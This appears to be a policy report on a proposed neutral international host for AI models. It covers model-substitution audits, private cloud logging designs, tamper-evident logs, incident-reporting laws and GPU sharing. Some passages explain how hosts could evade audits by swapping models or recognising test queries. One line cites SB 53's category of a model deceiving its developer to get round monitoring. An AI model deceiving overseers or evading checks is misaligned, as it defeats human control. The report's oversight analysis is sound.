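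### When honest machines disagree

Two machines running the same weights on the same prompt can get slightly different results, even if neither host is cheating. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order may differ between chips. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. An auditor can reduce the problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and comparing the probabilities at each word, but some difference remains.

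The auditor therefore has to allow a tolerance, which a dishonest host can exploit. In AFTUNE's tests with bfloat16, a common format that uses two bytes per number, rounding errors were about as large as some deliberate changes that altered the model's output. Jin and colleagues say a host would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a user was waiting, but they don't treat this as a guarantee. They consider float32, which uses four bytes, the minimum for checking answers. It reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the Geneva body also stored its weights in float32, the example model would grow from 2 TB to 8 TB.

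Allowing for false alarms lowers the 99.4% detection rate. Suppose that 1% of honest answers fail the comparison and that every answer from the wrong model fails it. An honest host would then have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 checks, so one failure doesn't prove cheating. If the auditor accuses the host only after four failures, it wrongly accuses an honest host 1.8% of the time, but the auditor's chance of catching a host that cheats on 5% of answers falls from 99.4% to 85%.

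The problem is greater for an auditor who sees only the text of the answers. Honest hosts differ in how they set randomness and discourage repeated words, and they add their own standing instructions to the prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for these differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual.

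TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B that it had classified as honest. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with another model. If every check were perfect, 200 requests would almost certainly expose the substitution. The test's actual detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, but it was zero in one, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release served from its developer's own platform. Two older tests never succeeded in the settings where the researchers compared them.

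Each audit took a few minutes of GPU time and cost less than $0.16 in fees. But the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, so a ministry couldn't run the test on a closed model. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares a model's choice of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, with that of a trusted reference. Its method told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested, and the paper warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest host. For a closed model, the developer's own service could be the reference. The ministries should collect its responses in advance, because an order like that of June 2026 could take the service offline.

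### Evidence that hosts serve altered models

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated ways a paid service could secretly substitute a cheaper model. They did not catch any company doing this. When they replaced models with compressed versions, programs trained to tell their outputs from the originals' were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, because the compressed version gives the same name and a host can instruct a model to give a false one.

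A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Confidential computing makes this harder, since a host that can't read prompts can't recognise a test by its content. The host might still recognise the auditor's account, so auditors should send their tests through ordinary ministry accounts. Cai and colleagues suggest using TEEs because the other methods have gaps like these.

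Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, has tested real services. Many companies serve these models, and users complained that results varied. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each company and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks tool calls, which are instructions the model sends to another program and which must follow an exact format. The table gives some results for one version of Kimi K2 on 15 November 2025.

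| Service or software | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format | Similarity to Moonshot's decisions to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's main service | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| SGLang, open-source serving software | 1,269 | 73% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

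Moonshot's own service scored as low as 83% when Moonshot compared it with itself, so the company accepts anything above 80%.

These differences are too large to ignore, but they don't prove that anyone cheated. Together's formatting score nearly matches that of the open-source software, which suggests a shared technical fault. Moonshot advises hosts to use the correct software versions and add a feature that forces the model to follow the format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar fault in another popular serving program, where the remedy was to use Kimi models with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation for the model. The scores of Groq and Nebius are harder to explain this way, and the published results don't give a cause. Moonshot also competes with the companies it tests.

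Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, later extended the project. It traces many of the complaints to incorrect settings but describes the remaining differences between hosts as widespread. The new version has six tests, including long mathematics problems, which expose compression damage that shorter tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before users do, and it plans a public ranking.

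The developer of a closed model could require the same tests before the Geneva body opened its service. The tests would catch honest mistakes that attestation can't, because a machine can load the right weights and still run them with the wrong settings. The manifest should therefore include the settings and standing instructions as well as the weights.

### Who can vouch for the hash

| Claim | Can a neutral host prove it today? | What the proof still depends on |
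|---|---|---|
| Approved software is running | Yes, with attestation | Genuine hardware that nobody has opened, and a review of the source code |
| The software loaded weights with a given hash | Yes, if the approved loader hashes them | Faster hashing for very large models |
| Those weights produced this answer | Yes, if the approved program signs the prompt, answer and weights' hash together | Engineering work, since Duddu and He tested only small models |
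| The hash belongs to the model the developer tested | No | The developer or an outside evaluator |

The developer can support the last claim by signing the hash and publishing it with its safety report. If all customers see the same hash, the developer can't secretly give one ministry a weaker model. But it could still have tested one version and published the hash of another.

A hash of the weights alone may also not be enough to identify the model. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same weights file, its hash can't show which of the two a ministry is using. The developer would have to sign a manifest that covers both the weights and Fable 5's additional classifiers.

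An outside evaluator can reduce the need to trust the developer, but only if it knows which weights it is testing. Evaluators who use a model through the developer's ordinary service never see a hash of the weights, so they can't connect their results to the file that the Geneva body later loads. Bicakci builds on an earlier idea, attestable audits, in which the evaluator runs its safety tests inside a TEE. The signed results include the model's hash, which a ministry can compare with the hash attached to the answers it receives.

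Someone also has to maintain the list of approved hashes. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency keeps its own manifest, and prefers a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium. The Geneva body has the same conflict, because its staff could add a cheaper model to the list. Its members could require signatures from both the developer and an evaluator for each new entry. But ministries may want a new model on the day of its release, before the evaluator has finished testing it. The body could offer the model once the developer had signed, and label every answer as coming from an untested version until the evaluator signed too.

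## What the host records: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and later private AI services

A ministry that has confirmed which model answered its question still needs to know how much of the question the Geneva body kept. Ordinary services can keep a lot by accident. A new software version might log more than the old one without any outsider noticing, or an engineer investigating a fault might record thousands of requests at the server that decrypts incoming traffic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives both examples and describes the servers Apple introduced in 2024 to handle harder AI requests from iPhones and Macs. Those servers lack the usual means of recording requests in either way.

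### How Apple keeps requests out of its records

The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers it has already checked can decrypt it. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, has no key to decrypt them. A server computes the answer, sends it back and deletes the request. In case a faulty program leaves data on the disk, the server's security chip encrypts the disk with a random key, never stores that key and picks a new one at every restart.

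Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use. The servers have no remote shell (a program for typing commands on a distant machine), no debugger and no general logging program. Only log fields and performance figures that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the servers. Engineers get no extra access during an outage, so they cannot look at the request that crashed a server.

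Apple could still write a program that copies prompts. To make that visible, it lists the measurement of all software it runs on these servers in a public append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. A device sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry, so Apple would have to list the copying program before any iPhone would send it prompts.

The list contains only hashes. Apple promises to publish the matching software within 90 days, or sooner if an update is available, so a copying program might run for three months before researchers could examine it. They would then have to search mostly compiled software for the fault, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. A neutral host could offer thirty ministries better terms by letting them inspect each version before they approve it.

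Apple also makes it hard to single out one user. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address, and carry a single-use credential that does not identify the sender. A spy who controlled one server would therefore receive only a few random requests. The Geneva body could offer only part of this protection. It has to know which ministry to bill, but a relay could still hide which official sent the request.

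### Apple's software on Google's machines

In January 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Private Cloud Compute had previously run only on Apple's own chips. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) confirmed the arrangement for Google in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* and identified the GPUs as Blackwell generation.

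Apple's arrangement with Google is the largest known case of one company running its private AI service on another's machines. Google operates the hardware, while Apple controls the software, and Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. To keep a hostile host out, Apple relies on the TEE and also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the software underneath the confidential virtual machine. The two companies wrote an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

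An append-only register lists every Google Cloud machine in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest manufacturer could not forge the whole attestation, although Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American.

Some of what Apple announced in June was still planned, since the company said it would add the protections gradually over a summer preview. It promised to publish an updated security guide later in the year. The service is still vendor-run, and an American order to either Apple or Google could stop it.

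### WhatsApp, Google and Cohere compared

Three other services also promise that their operators cannot read prompts. The table relies mainly on the companies' own descriptions.

| Service | What leaves the protected machines | Who can read it | Who outside the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing, from Meta | Approved log messages, redacted error reports, counters and web searches | Meta, and search companies for the searches | Eligible researchers can inspect programs, but not models or standing instructions |
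| Google Private AI Compute | Anonymous statistics and redacted log messages | Google | Auditors hired by Google, while others can see hashes of the programs |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted, in beta | Model name, speed, timing and amount of data | Cohere and the infrastructure operator | The customer, with every request |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains its logging in the most detail. A program's text log message leaves the machine only if it matches a pattern on an approved list. The list is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the measurement. Counters do not go through this filter, because Meta considers plain numbers safe.

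Engineers can see every log message during start-up, but they permanently lose that access when the machine creates the key it will use to receive users' data. A neutral host could copy this rule, which would let its staff investigate many faults before any prompt arrived.

Web search is a larger privacy gap. If the model needs current information, it sends a readable search query to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each, but these could still reveal the place, the disease and the number of deaths in a confidential outbreak report. Users can switch web search off, and ministries that do sensitive work should do so.

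Meta has the internet company Cloudflare record and sign a hash of each software component so that outsiders can check the software. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, lists weaknesses in the system: entries never expired, different components' entries were not kept apart, and outsiders could not reproduce the software images. Meta's October paper describes expiry dates and separate lists for each component.

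Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private chatbot built on this system, on 13 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 of the lists that month and found 30 still at their initial position and 10 that Meta had never started. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could have used the lists to notice a change in the software, though it does not show that Meta read any conversations. A neutral host should pay somebody independent to watch its list.

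Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that lets no data out by default. The service runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs, in a hardened system that the company considers comparable to a trusted execution environment (TEE). It produces statistics with methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person's data is in them. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations but had not yet done so.

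Google paid the security consultancy NCC Group for a review that took 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the three main programs no longer saved a copy of their memory when they crashed, but noted that engineers could still see the programs' error messages. Google replied that its software removes everything from these messages except fixed phrases that programmers wrote in advance, though it could not rule out bugs. The reviewers recommended an outside audit of the logging rules. They could not confirm that only those three programs handle readable user data.

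Their main conclusion was that the design protects users' data well from a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose it. Google's central system decides which servers count as genuine, and the company could make it approve a modified one. A government would address an order to the organisation, so the design is weakest against the threat from which a foreign ministry most needs protection. A neutral host would avoid this weakness by splitting the approval among several members.

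Cohere keeps no prompts or answers, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that it would have no readable text to hand over if compelled. Each answer comes with an attestation that the customer can keep. On Intel processors, Intel's attestation service signs the attestation, so an auditor can verify it later. On AMD processors, a temporary key in the customer's own software signs it, and Cohere's *Compliance* acknowledges that a third party cannot verify it afterwards. A neutral host whose members might dispute an answer months later needs the Intel arrangement or another signature that third parties can still verify.

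None of these designs hides everything about a request. Cohere's *Security Model* lists timing and size among the remaining risks. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer could infer the length of prompts and answers from Google's encrypted traffic, and Trail of Bits reported that Meta did not mask the size of answers. An observer who saw a foreign ministry's requests triple at three in the morning could guess that a crisis had begun.

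Padding all short answers to the same size would hide their lengths. In the earlier example, a limit of 1 GB a day allowed 500,000 answers of 2 KB. If the Geneva body padded each answer to 4 KB, the same limit would allow 250,000.

### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Developers want to see how people attack their models, which is why Anthropic retained Fable 5 customers' data. Governments want to catch hostile users. But a ministry that sends the host a list of informants doesn't want anyone to read it, for any reason. A developer is unlikely to license a dangerous model to a host that does no monitoring, so developers and users need to compromise.

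The host could run automated checks inside the TEE. Google does this with modules that compare answers with its policies. Meta also hides how much traffic its classifiers receive, so that its staff cannot infer the results. Good Morning America reported that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that Incognito Chat steers users towards helpful information, then refuses, and eventually stops responding.

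Automated checks can stop a harmful answer immediately, but they miss techniques that the classifier's makers did not anticipate, such as the one Amazon's researchers found. If the machine does not retain requests, the checks also miss an attack split into dozens of harmless-looking questions. No person sees the failures, so the developer may not learn that the classifier needs improving.

False alarms are also hard to correct. Suppose that 50 of the Geneva body's 500,000 daily requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. It would block about 50 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful. The host could not treat a block as proof of misuse, and an official contesting one would have to show somebody the prompt.

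Another compromise is a sealed log. The program in the TEE encrypts a copy of each conversation, and only a quorum of key holders can open it. If investigators traced a cyberattack to a ministry's account, the quorum could open that account's records for the relevant days. This would help with the split attack, because a person could read the questions together.

A sealed log does not help detect anything until the key holders have a reason to open it. If the program stores only conversations that a classifier has flagged, the log also omits any that the classifier missed. The host could no longer give a court Cohere's answer, because anyone who could compel enough key holders could obtain readable text. With a separate key for each day, the holders could destroy old records on schedule by destroying their shares of the key, but the ministries would have to trust them to do so.

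The host could instead collect totals without content, such as the number of requests each ministry makes per day. A sudden rise might reveal a stolen account or an attempt to train an imitation of the model on its answers. But a single request for help with a biological weapon would not noticeably change the total. Small totals can also help identify people, because if an office of two has one refused request, only two people could have made it. Adding random noise of about five requests to each total would hide that refusal and barely affect a count of 40,000, but it would make a count of three useless.

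Automated checks and totals seem enough for everyday work in the online tier of the two-tier host described earlier. In the secure tier, the developer could reasonably ask for sealed copies of every conversation, and the approved teams could decide whether to accept this in exchange for access to the model. A ministry that refused could still use the online tier.

### A minimal log

A host needs some records even if it keeps no prompts. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that operators need enough information to keep the service available, but not enough to reconstruct confidential data. The record it describes for each attestation or key release includes the virtual machine, the software version and measurement, the policy version, the decision, the time, the verifier and the reason for any failure. The record excludes prompts, keys, customer data and confidential model names.

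The table extends this to a log for the Geneva body. The contents, readers and periods are a proposal.

| Entry | What it records | Who may read it | How long the host keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key release | The fields that NVIDIA lists | All ministries, the developer and the auditor | As long as the host exists |
| Software and weight hashes | The hash of each approved version, its signers and the dates of use | The public | As long as the host exists |
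| Administrator action | The person, a second person who approved it, the machine, the action and the time | The host's security staff, the auditor, and the developer if the machine holds its weights | Five years |
| Usage total | Requests and tokens per ministry per day | That ministry and the host's billing staff, while the developer sees only the sum | Two years |
| Refusals | The number per ministry per week in a few broad categories, omitted if below ten | That ministry and the auditor, while the developer sees only the sum | One year |
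| Incident | What happened, when staff discovered it, what it affected and whom they told | All ministries, the developer and the auditor, with a public summary after the repair | As long as the host exists |

The program inside the TEE should write the usage and refusal entries in a fixed format with no free-text fields. As in Meta's system, the format should be part of the measured software, so that the host's staff cannot add a field for prompts without the members' approval. Incident reports need free text, so a second person should check each one for pasted prompts.

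The same limits need to apply in emergencies. NVIDIA lets the operator restart or replace a failed machine without giving the operator readable keys or access to the protected software. A repaired machine still has to match an approved measurement before it receives the key.

NVIDIA also expects the parties to agree on logging rules in advance, and lets the organisation that owns the data decide how long to keep outputs and logs. Thirty ministries may each have a different archive law, so the simplest solution is for each ministry to keep its prompts and answers on its own computers, with the signed proof of which model produced the answers. WhatsApp similarly lets users turn on reports that their phone generates and save them with the attestation.

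If the refusal totals showed an unusual pattern, the auditor could ask the ministry to investigate. That would work if an official had misused an account, but not if the ministry itself were responsible for the misuse. In that case, the members would have to decide whether to suspend the ministry, and the totals would be their only evidence unless sealed copies existed.

### Exposing a deleted entry

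Someone who misuses an administrator account has a reason to delete the log entry that records it. A hash chain makes such a deletion visible because each hash covers both a new entry and the previous hash.

The example below replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic and each entry's text with a two-digit number. The chain starts at 0, and each new value is the remainder after dividing (10 × the previous value + the entry's number) by 97.

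| Entry | Number | Chain value | Chain value if someone deletes the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key released to server A | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Technician opens server B | 58 | 230 + 58 = 288, remainder 94 | Deleted |
| Members approve new software | 41 | 940 + 41 = 981, remainder 11 | 230 + 41 = 271, remainder 77 |
| Server B returns to service | 12 | 110 + 12 = 122, remainder 25 | 770 + 12 = 782, remainder 6 |

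A ministry that had saved the value 25 would see that the shortened log gives 6. A dishonest administrator could easily invent another entry that led to 25 with this simple arithmetic, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 makes that impractical.

The host could still recalculate the whole chain after a deletion, so it has to send the latest value to people it does not control. If all thirty ministries received the 32-byte value every hour, an administrator would have at most an hour to delete an entry unnoticed. The host should send a value even when nothing has happened, because otherwise the ministries could not tell a quiet hour from one in which the host withheld the value. The ministries should also compare their values, in case the host shows them different logs.

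Different readers can share one chain if it contains only a hash of each entry, calculated with a random salt so that nobody can guess the entry from its hash. Each ministry can then check the whole chain but read only the entries that concern it. A Merkle tree would let a ministry check a single entry without downloading the rest. Users of the log that Cloudflare keeps for Meta, which is not a Merkle tree, rely on Cloudflare's signatures and a counter that rises with each signature.

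A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the key holders should keep a separate log of the keys they release, and the auditor should compare it with the host's record of restarts. Any restart or key release without a match in the other record would need an explanation.

### Who must report an incident

Two American state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents with the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

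The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
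- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows much of California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report.

Both laws place the duty on the developer, which California defines as whoever trained the model or began training it. A separate host that only runs the model has no such duty under either law. If someone stole a model's weights from the Geneva body and people were hurt as a result, the developer would have to report it, even though the Geneva body might be the only one that knew about it.

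The hosting contract has to close this gap. If it required the host to tell the developer within 24 hours of discovering a possible incident, a developer in New York would have time to investigate and report it. The contract should also cover incidents that the laws leave out. For example, California's definition of unauthorised access excludes a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, but the developer would want to know about it at once.

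The minimal log could supply most of a California report, which includes the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Linking a real-world attack to a particular conversation would be much harder without sealed copies. California's reporting system also accepts reports from members of the public, so the host could file one if the developer did not. The contract should expressly allow this, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise discourage it.

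## Shared hosts already running: Public AI and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Two organisations already run large models on shared machines for outside users. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers a chat service and developer access to models built by public institutions. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, lets scientists run experiments on a model's internals. Both serve open-weight models, so their experience is evidence about sharing machines but not about keeping weights secret.

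### Public AI's Inference Utility

Public AI launched its Inference Utility in September 2025 with the release of Apertus, a Swiss model with up to 70 billion parameters. Public AI's *About us* names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders. Another nonprofit, Metagov, receives and manages the money as Public AI's fiscal sponsor.

Partners donate much of Public AI's computing power. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) lists the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, the cloud companies Amazon and Cudo, and national computing initiatives in Australia, Germany and Singapore. A load balancer sends each request to one of the partners' sites. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centres can train a model but are not set up to serve the public around the clock. Public AI also plans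 to raise money from governments, advertising and paid tiers.

Besides Apertus, the service has hosted Singapore's SEA-LION, Spain's ALIA and the European model EuroLLM. Public AI describes its models as vetted and its selection process as open, but its description gives no criteria. It invites laboratories and governments to email it about hosting their models. A neutral host would need written criteria, because turning down a member's national model could cause a diplomatic dispute.

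Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives rare figures for what such a service costs. For the launch, the team planned three groups of eight A100 GPUs in Amazon's Zurich region, which would use about $124,000 of credits over three months. If all 24 GPUs ran without a break, the price would be:

$124,000 ÷ (24 GPUs × 2,190 hours) = about $2.36 per GPU-hour

The team aimed to serve 2,500 people at once. The credits lasted longer than expected, partly because the software grouped requests into batches that kept the GPUs 70% to 80% busy. Public AI later added ordinary Intel processors, which are cheaper and fast enough for models with about 8 billion parameters.

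The usage figures are hard to compare. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in its first week. The notes of a project meeting, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), list 1,534 active users but describe the number as unreliable. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, report thousands of users a day and thousands at the same time during peaks. Public AI's founder wrote that account with employees of Amazon and Intel, which supply the service.

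There is even less evidence about reliability, and no uptime record appears to be public. At the November meeting, the team was still discussing whether to use outside uptime trackers, and it had no staging server (a separate copy of the service for testing changes). Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* reports a speed of 148 tokens a second for the smaller Apertus model, which is fast enough for conversation but doesn't show how often the service is available. A ministry would need a contract that set a minimum uptime before it could rely on the service for urgent work.

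Using several operators protects the service against losing one of them. Before a stage demonstration in Zurich, the team moved most of its traffic to Amazon from partners that included Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich centre in Germany. It could presumably move traffic back if Amazon withdrew, since any operator is allowed to keep a copy of open weights. But in the design Jourdan and colleagues describe, the login system, safety filter and main database also run on Amazon, so users might lose access even if the GPUs in Germany still worked. A neutral host would need to duplicate those parts as well as the model.

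### Experiments inside a shared model

A chat service returns only answers, but scientists who study how models work need to see and change the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Few universities can do this with the largest models, because they lack the hardware and engineers to run them. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, describes how NDIF offers this access remotely:

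1. A researcher writes Python code with a library called NNsight. For example, the code might send the prompt "hello", replace the output of one layer with other numbers, and save the effect on the answer.
2. NNsight works out where the researcher's steps fit between the model's own steps.
3. NDIF runs both sets of steps on machines that already hold the weights.
4. The researcher receives only the results that the code asked to save.

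Many researchers can use one loaded copy because each experiment changes the values computed for its own request, not the shared weights. Bau planned to host a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 810 GB, which fits on a server with eight 141 GB H200 GPUs. If twenty researchers each loaded their own copy, they would need 160 GPUs. With NDIF they can share eight, though they may have to wait their turn.

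The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF, and Northeastern University in Boston develops it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the University of Illinois provides the computing cluster. NDIF lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four older A40 GPUs each, 32 GPUs in total. Researchers and students use it free of charge, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps NDIF recruit them.

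Bau also wants this kind of service to host closed models eventually, and calls the NSF service an initial "neutral host". It would be neutral between a developer and the companies that build on its model, which may not want to show each other their work. But it would not be neutral between countries, because one government pays for it.

Like RAND, Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service to prevent theft of closed weights. Researchers could do most of their work there and download only small results. Bau estimates that a thief would need the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years to copy the weights. The service would still have to inspect researchers' code more strictly than a chat service inspects prompts, because code that can save a layer's output might also be able to save its weights.

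### What a host of open weights can leave out

| Problem | Host of open-weight models | Host of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Harmless, since anyone can download them | Needs protected hardware, guards and limits on outgoing data |
| Withdrawal by the developer | The host keeps its copy | The developer may withhold the key or end the contract |
| Proof of which model answered | An auditor can download the model and repeat the work | Needs attestation or the developer's help |
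| Secrecy of prompts | Needs protection from the host | Needs protection from the host and the developer's software |
| Too few GPUs | Any suitable machine can help | Only approved machines can help |

Keeping prompts secret remains difficult. Public AI promises not to share prompts or use them for training by default, and it lets users delete their chats, but users have to trust it to keep these promises. Metagov's newer Inference Cooperative runs some models in encrypted enclaves, a form of confidential computing, and says that even its own staff cannot read the prompts. If that protection failed, members' prompts would be exposed, but no developer would lose a secret model. An open-weight host could therefore use confidential computing without first persuading a developer that the hardware would withstand a hostile state.

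### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The gap is wider for some specialised work. In the July exploit tests described earlier, Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models.

Models from public institutions are further behind. Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, according to an estimate reported in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026). Its developers reported a score of 69.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored above 92%, according to Sanders and Schneier. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better, but a Swiss company that uses Apertus says it still trails other open-weight models on multi-step tasks.

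A host that serves only publicly developed models thus offers less capable models than one that also serves the best commercial open-weight models, but its members can inspect how the developers trained them. This is why AI Singapore chose Apertus as the basis for a version of SEA-LION.

A weaker model can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office will benefit most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city, but had not used it in any client project by September. Liip found that the model's answers strayed too far from the sources it was given.

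A shared host of open-weight models is enough for work that needs only the quality the best closed models offered several months ago. A ministry could test this on 200 of its own past tasks by having officials grade answers from an open and a closed model without knowing which model wrote each answer. If the open model did well enough, the ministry would gain a service that no developer could withdraw. Open models would often pass such a test for summaries and translations. A cyber-defence unit would probably still need a closed model, but it could use the open one as a fallback.

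### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators also need access to closed models to check developers' safety claims. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by a RUSI taskforce in May 2026, contains proposals for this access. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project and also develops closed models that such evaluators would test.

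The taskforce uses three tiers of access, which it took from earlier research:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see or do | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send prompts, see answers and read basic documents | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses |
| AL2, grey box | See some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on chosen data | A better search for hidden abilities and weaknesses |
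| AL3, white box | See the weights, design, training data and the developer's own test results | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

The taskforce wants developers and evaluators to share a vocabulary for these tiers, practices for granting and ending access, and information about security incidents. It does not propose sharing computers or models. The controls it suggests include TEEs, work environments that data cannot leave, and credentials that expire automatically.

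Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Even ordinary prompting carries a medium risk of theft, because an evaluator could train an imitation of the model on its answers. The ratings are expert judgements, and the taskforce expects to revise them as evidence accumulates.

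A neutral host with an interface like NDIF's could let evaluators examine the same weights file that the ministries use and sign its hash together with their results. This would provide the missing proof, discussed earlier, that the model in service is the one the evaluators tested.

The taskforce rates the risk of theft through access to the computing infrastructure as only medium, which is too low for the host's own staff. Administrators work on the machines every day and, without confidential computing, could copy the weights. The rating may be right for an evaluator on a short visit.

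### What ten countries save by sharing GPUs

Each country that runs its own service has to buy enough GPUs for its busiest hours, and many of them sit idle the rest of the time. A shared host can use one country's idle GPUs to meet another's peak.

The following example is an illustration. Ten countries each need 1,000 GPUs on average. Their demand varies with a standard deviation of 300, which measures how far it typically strays from the average. If demand follows a bell curve, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations is enough 99% of the time. A country on its own therefore needs:

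1,000 + 2.33 × 300 = 1,699 GPUs

Ten such countries need 16,990. If they share, their average demand is simply 10,000, but the variation grows more slowly because a busy hour in one country often coincides with a quiet one in another. For independent demands, the squares of the standard deviations add up:

√(10 × 300²) = √900,000 = about 949

The shared host needs 10,000 + 2.33 × 949 ≈ 12,210 GPUs, which is 4,780 (28%) fewer. At the $2.36 per GPU-hour in Public AI's launch plan, this would save about $99 million a year, although newer GPUs cost more to rent than A100s.

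Most of the gain comes from the first few members. Four countries would already save 21%, so sharing would be worthwhile even before a large treaty.

The calculation assumes that one country's demand reveals nothing about another's. Some peaks are local in this way, such as those that *meeting 2025-11-10* attributes to programming contests in Spain. Others arrive together. Neighbouring countries work the same hours, officials everywhere try a new model on its release day, and an epidemic would keep every health ministry busy at once. Correlation measures how closely demands move together, from 0 for independent demands to 1 for demands that rise and fall in step. With a correlation of r between every pair of countries, the combined standard deviation becomes:

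√(900,000 × (1 + 9r))

| Correlation | GPUs needed together | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,210 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 13,047 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 13,985 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 15,184 | 11% |
| 1 | 16,990 | None |

A host could reduce the correlation by choosing members in different time zones, since offices in Brazil are closed for most of the Japanese working day. But a foreign order that shut down a popular closed model would send all the members to the shared host within hours. If the members joined mainly to insure against such an order, they should plan for the bottom rows of the table.

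Rules about where data may go also reduce the saving. If three of the ten countries required all their requests to be processed domestically, they would need 1,699 GPUs each and the other seven would share about 8,849. The total would be 13,946, which cuts the saving from 28% to 18%. Public AI faces the same conflict. Its Amazon site keeps users' data in Switzerland, but Public AI has also sent much of its traffic to Austria and Germany.

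Closed models make sharing even harder because the protected hardware described earlier cannot easily switch between them. An open-weight host could switch a server to another model by loading a different file. Suppose each country divided its demand equally among three models, demand for each model varied independently, and each model needed its own servers. The ten countries together would then need about 13,830 GPUs instead of 12,210.

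### Who gets served in a shortage

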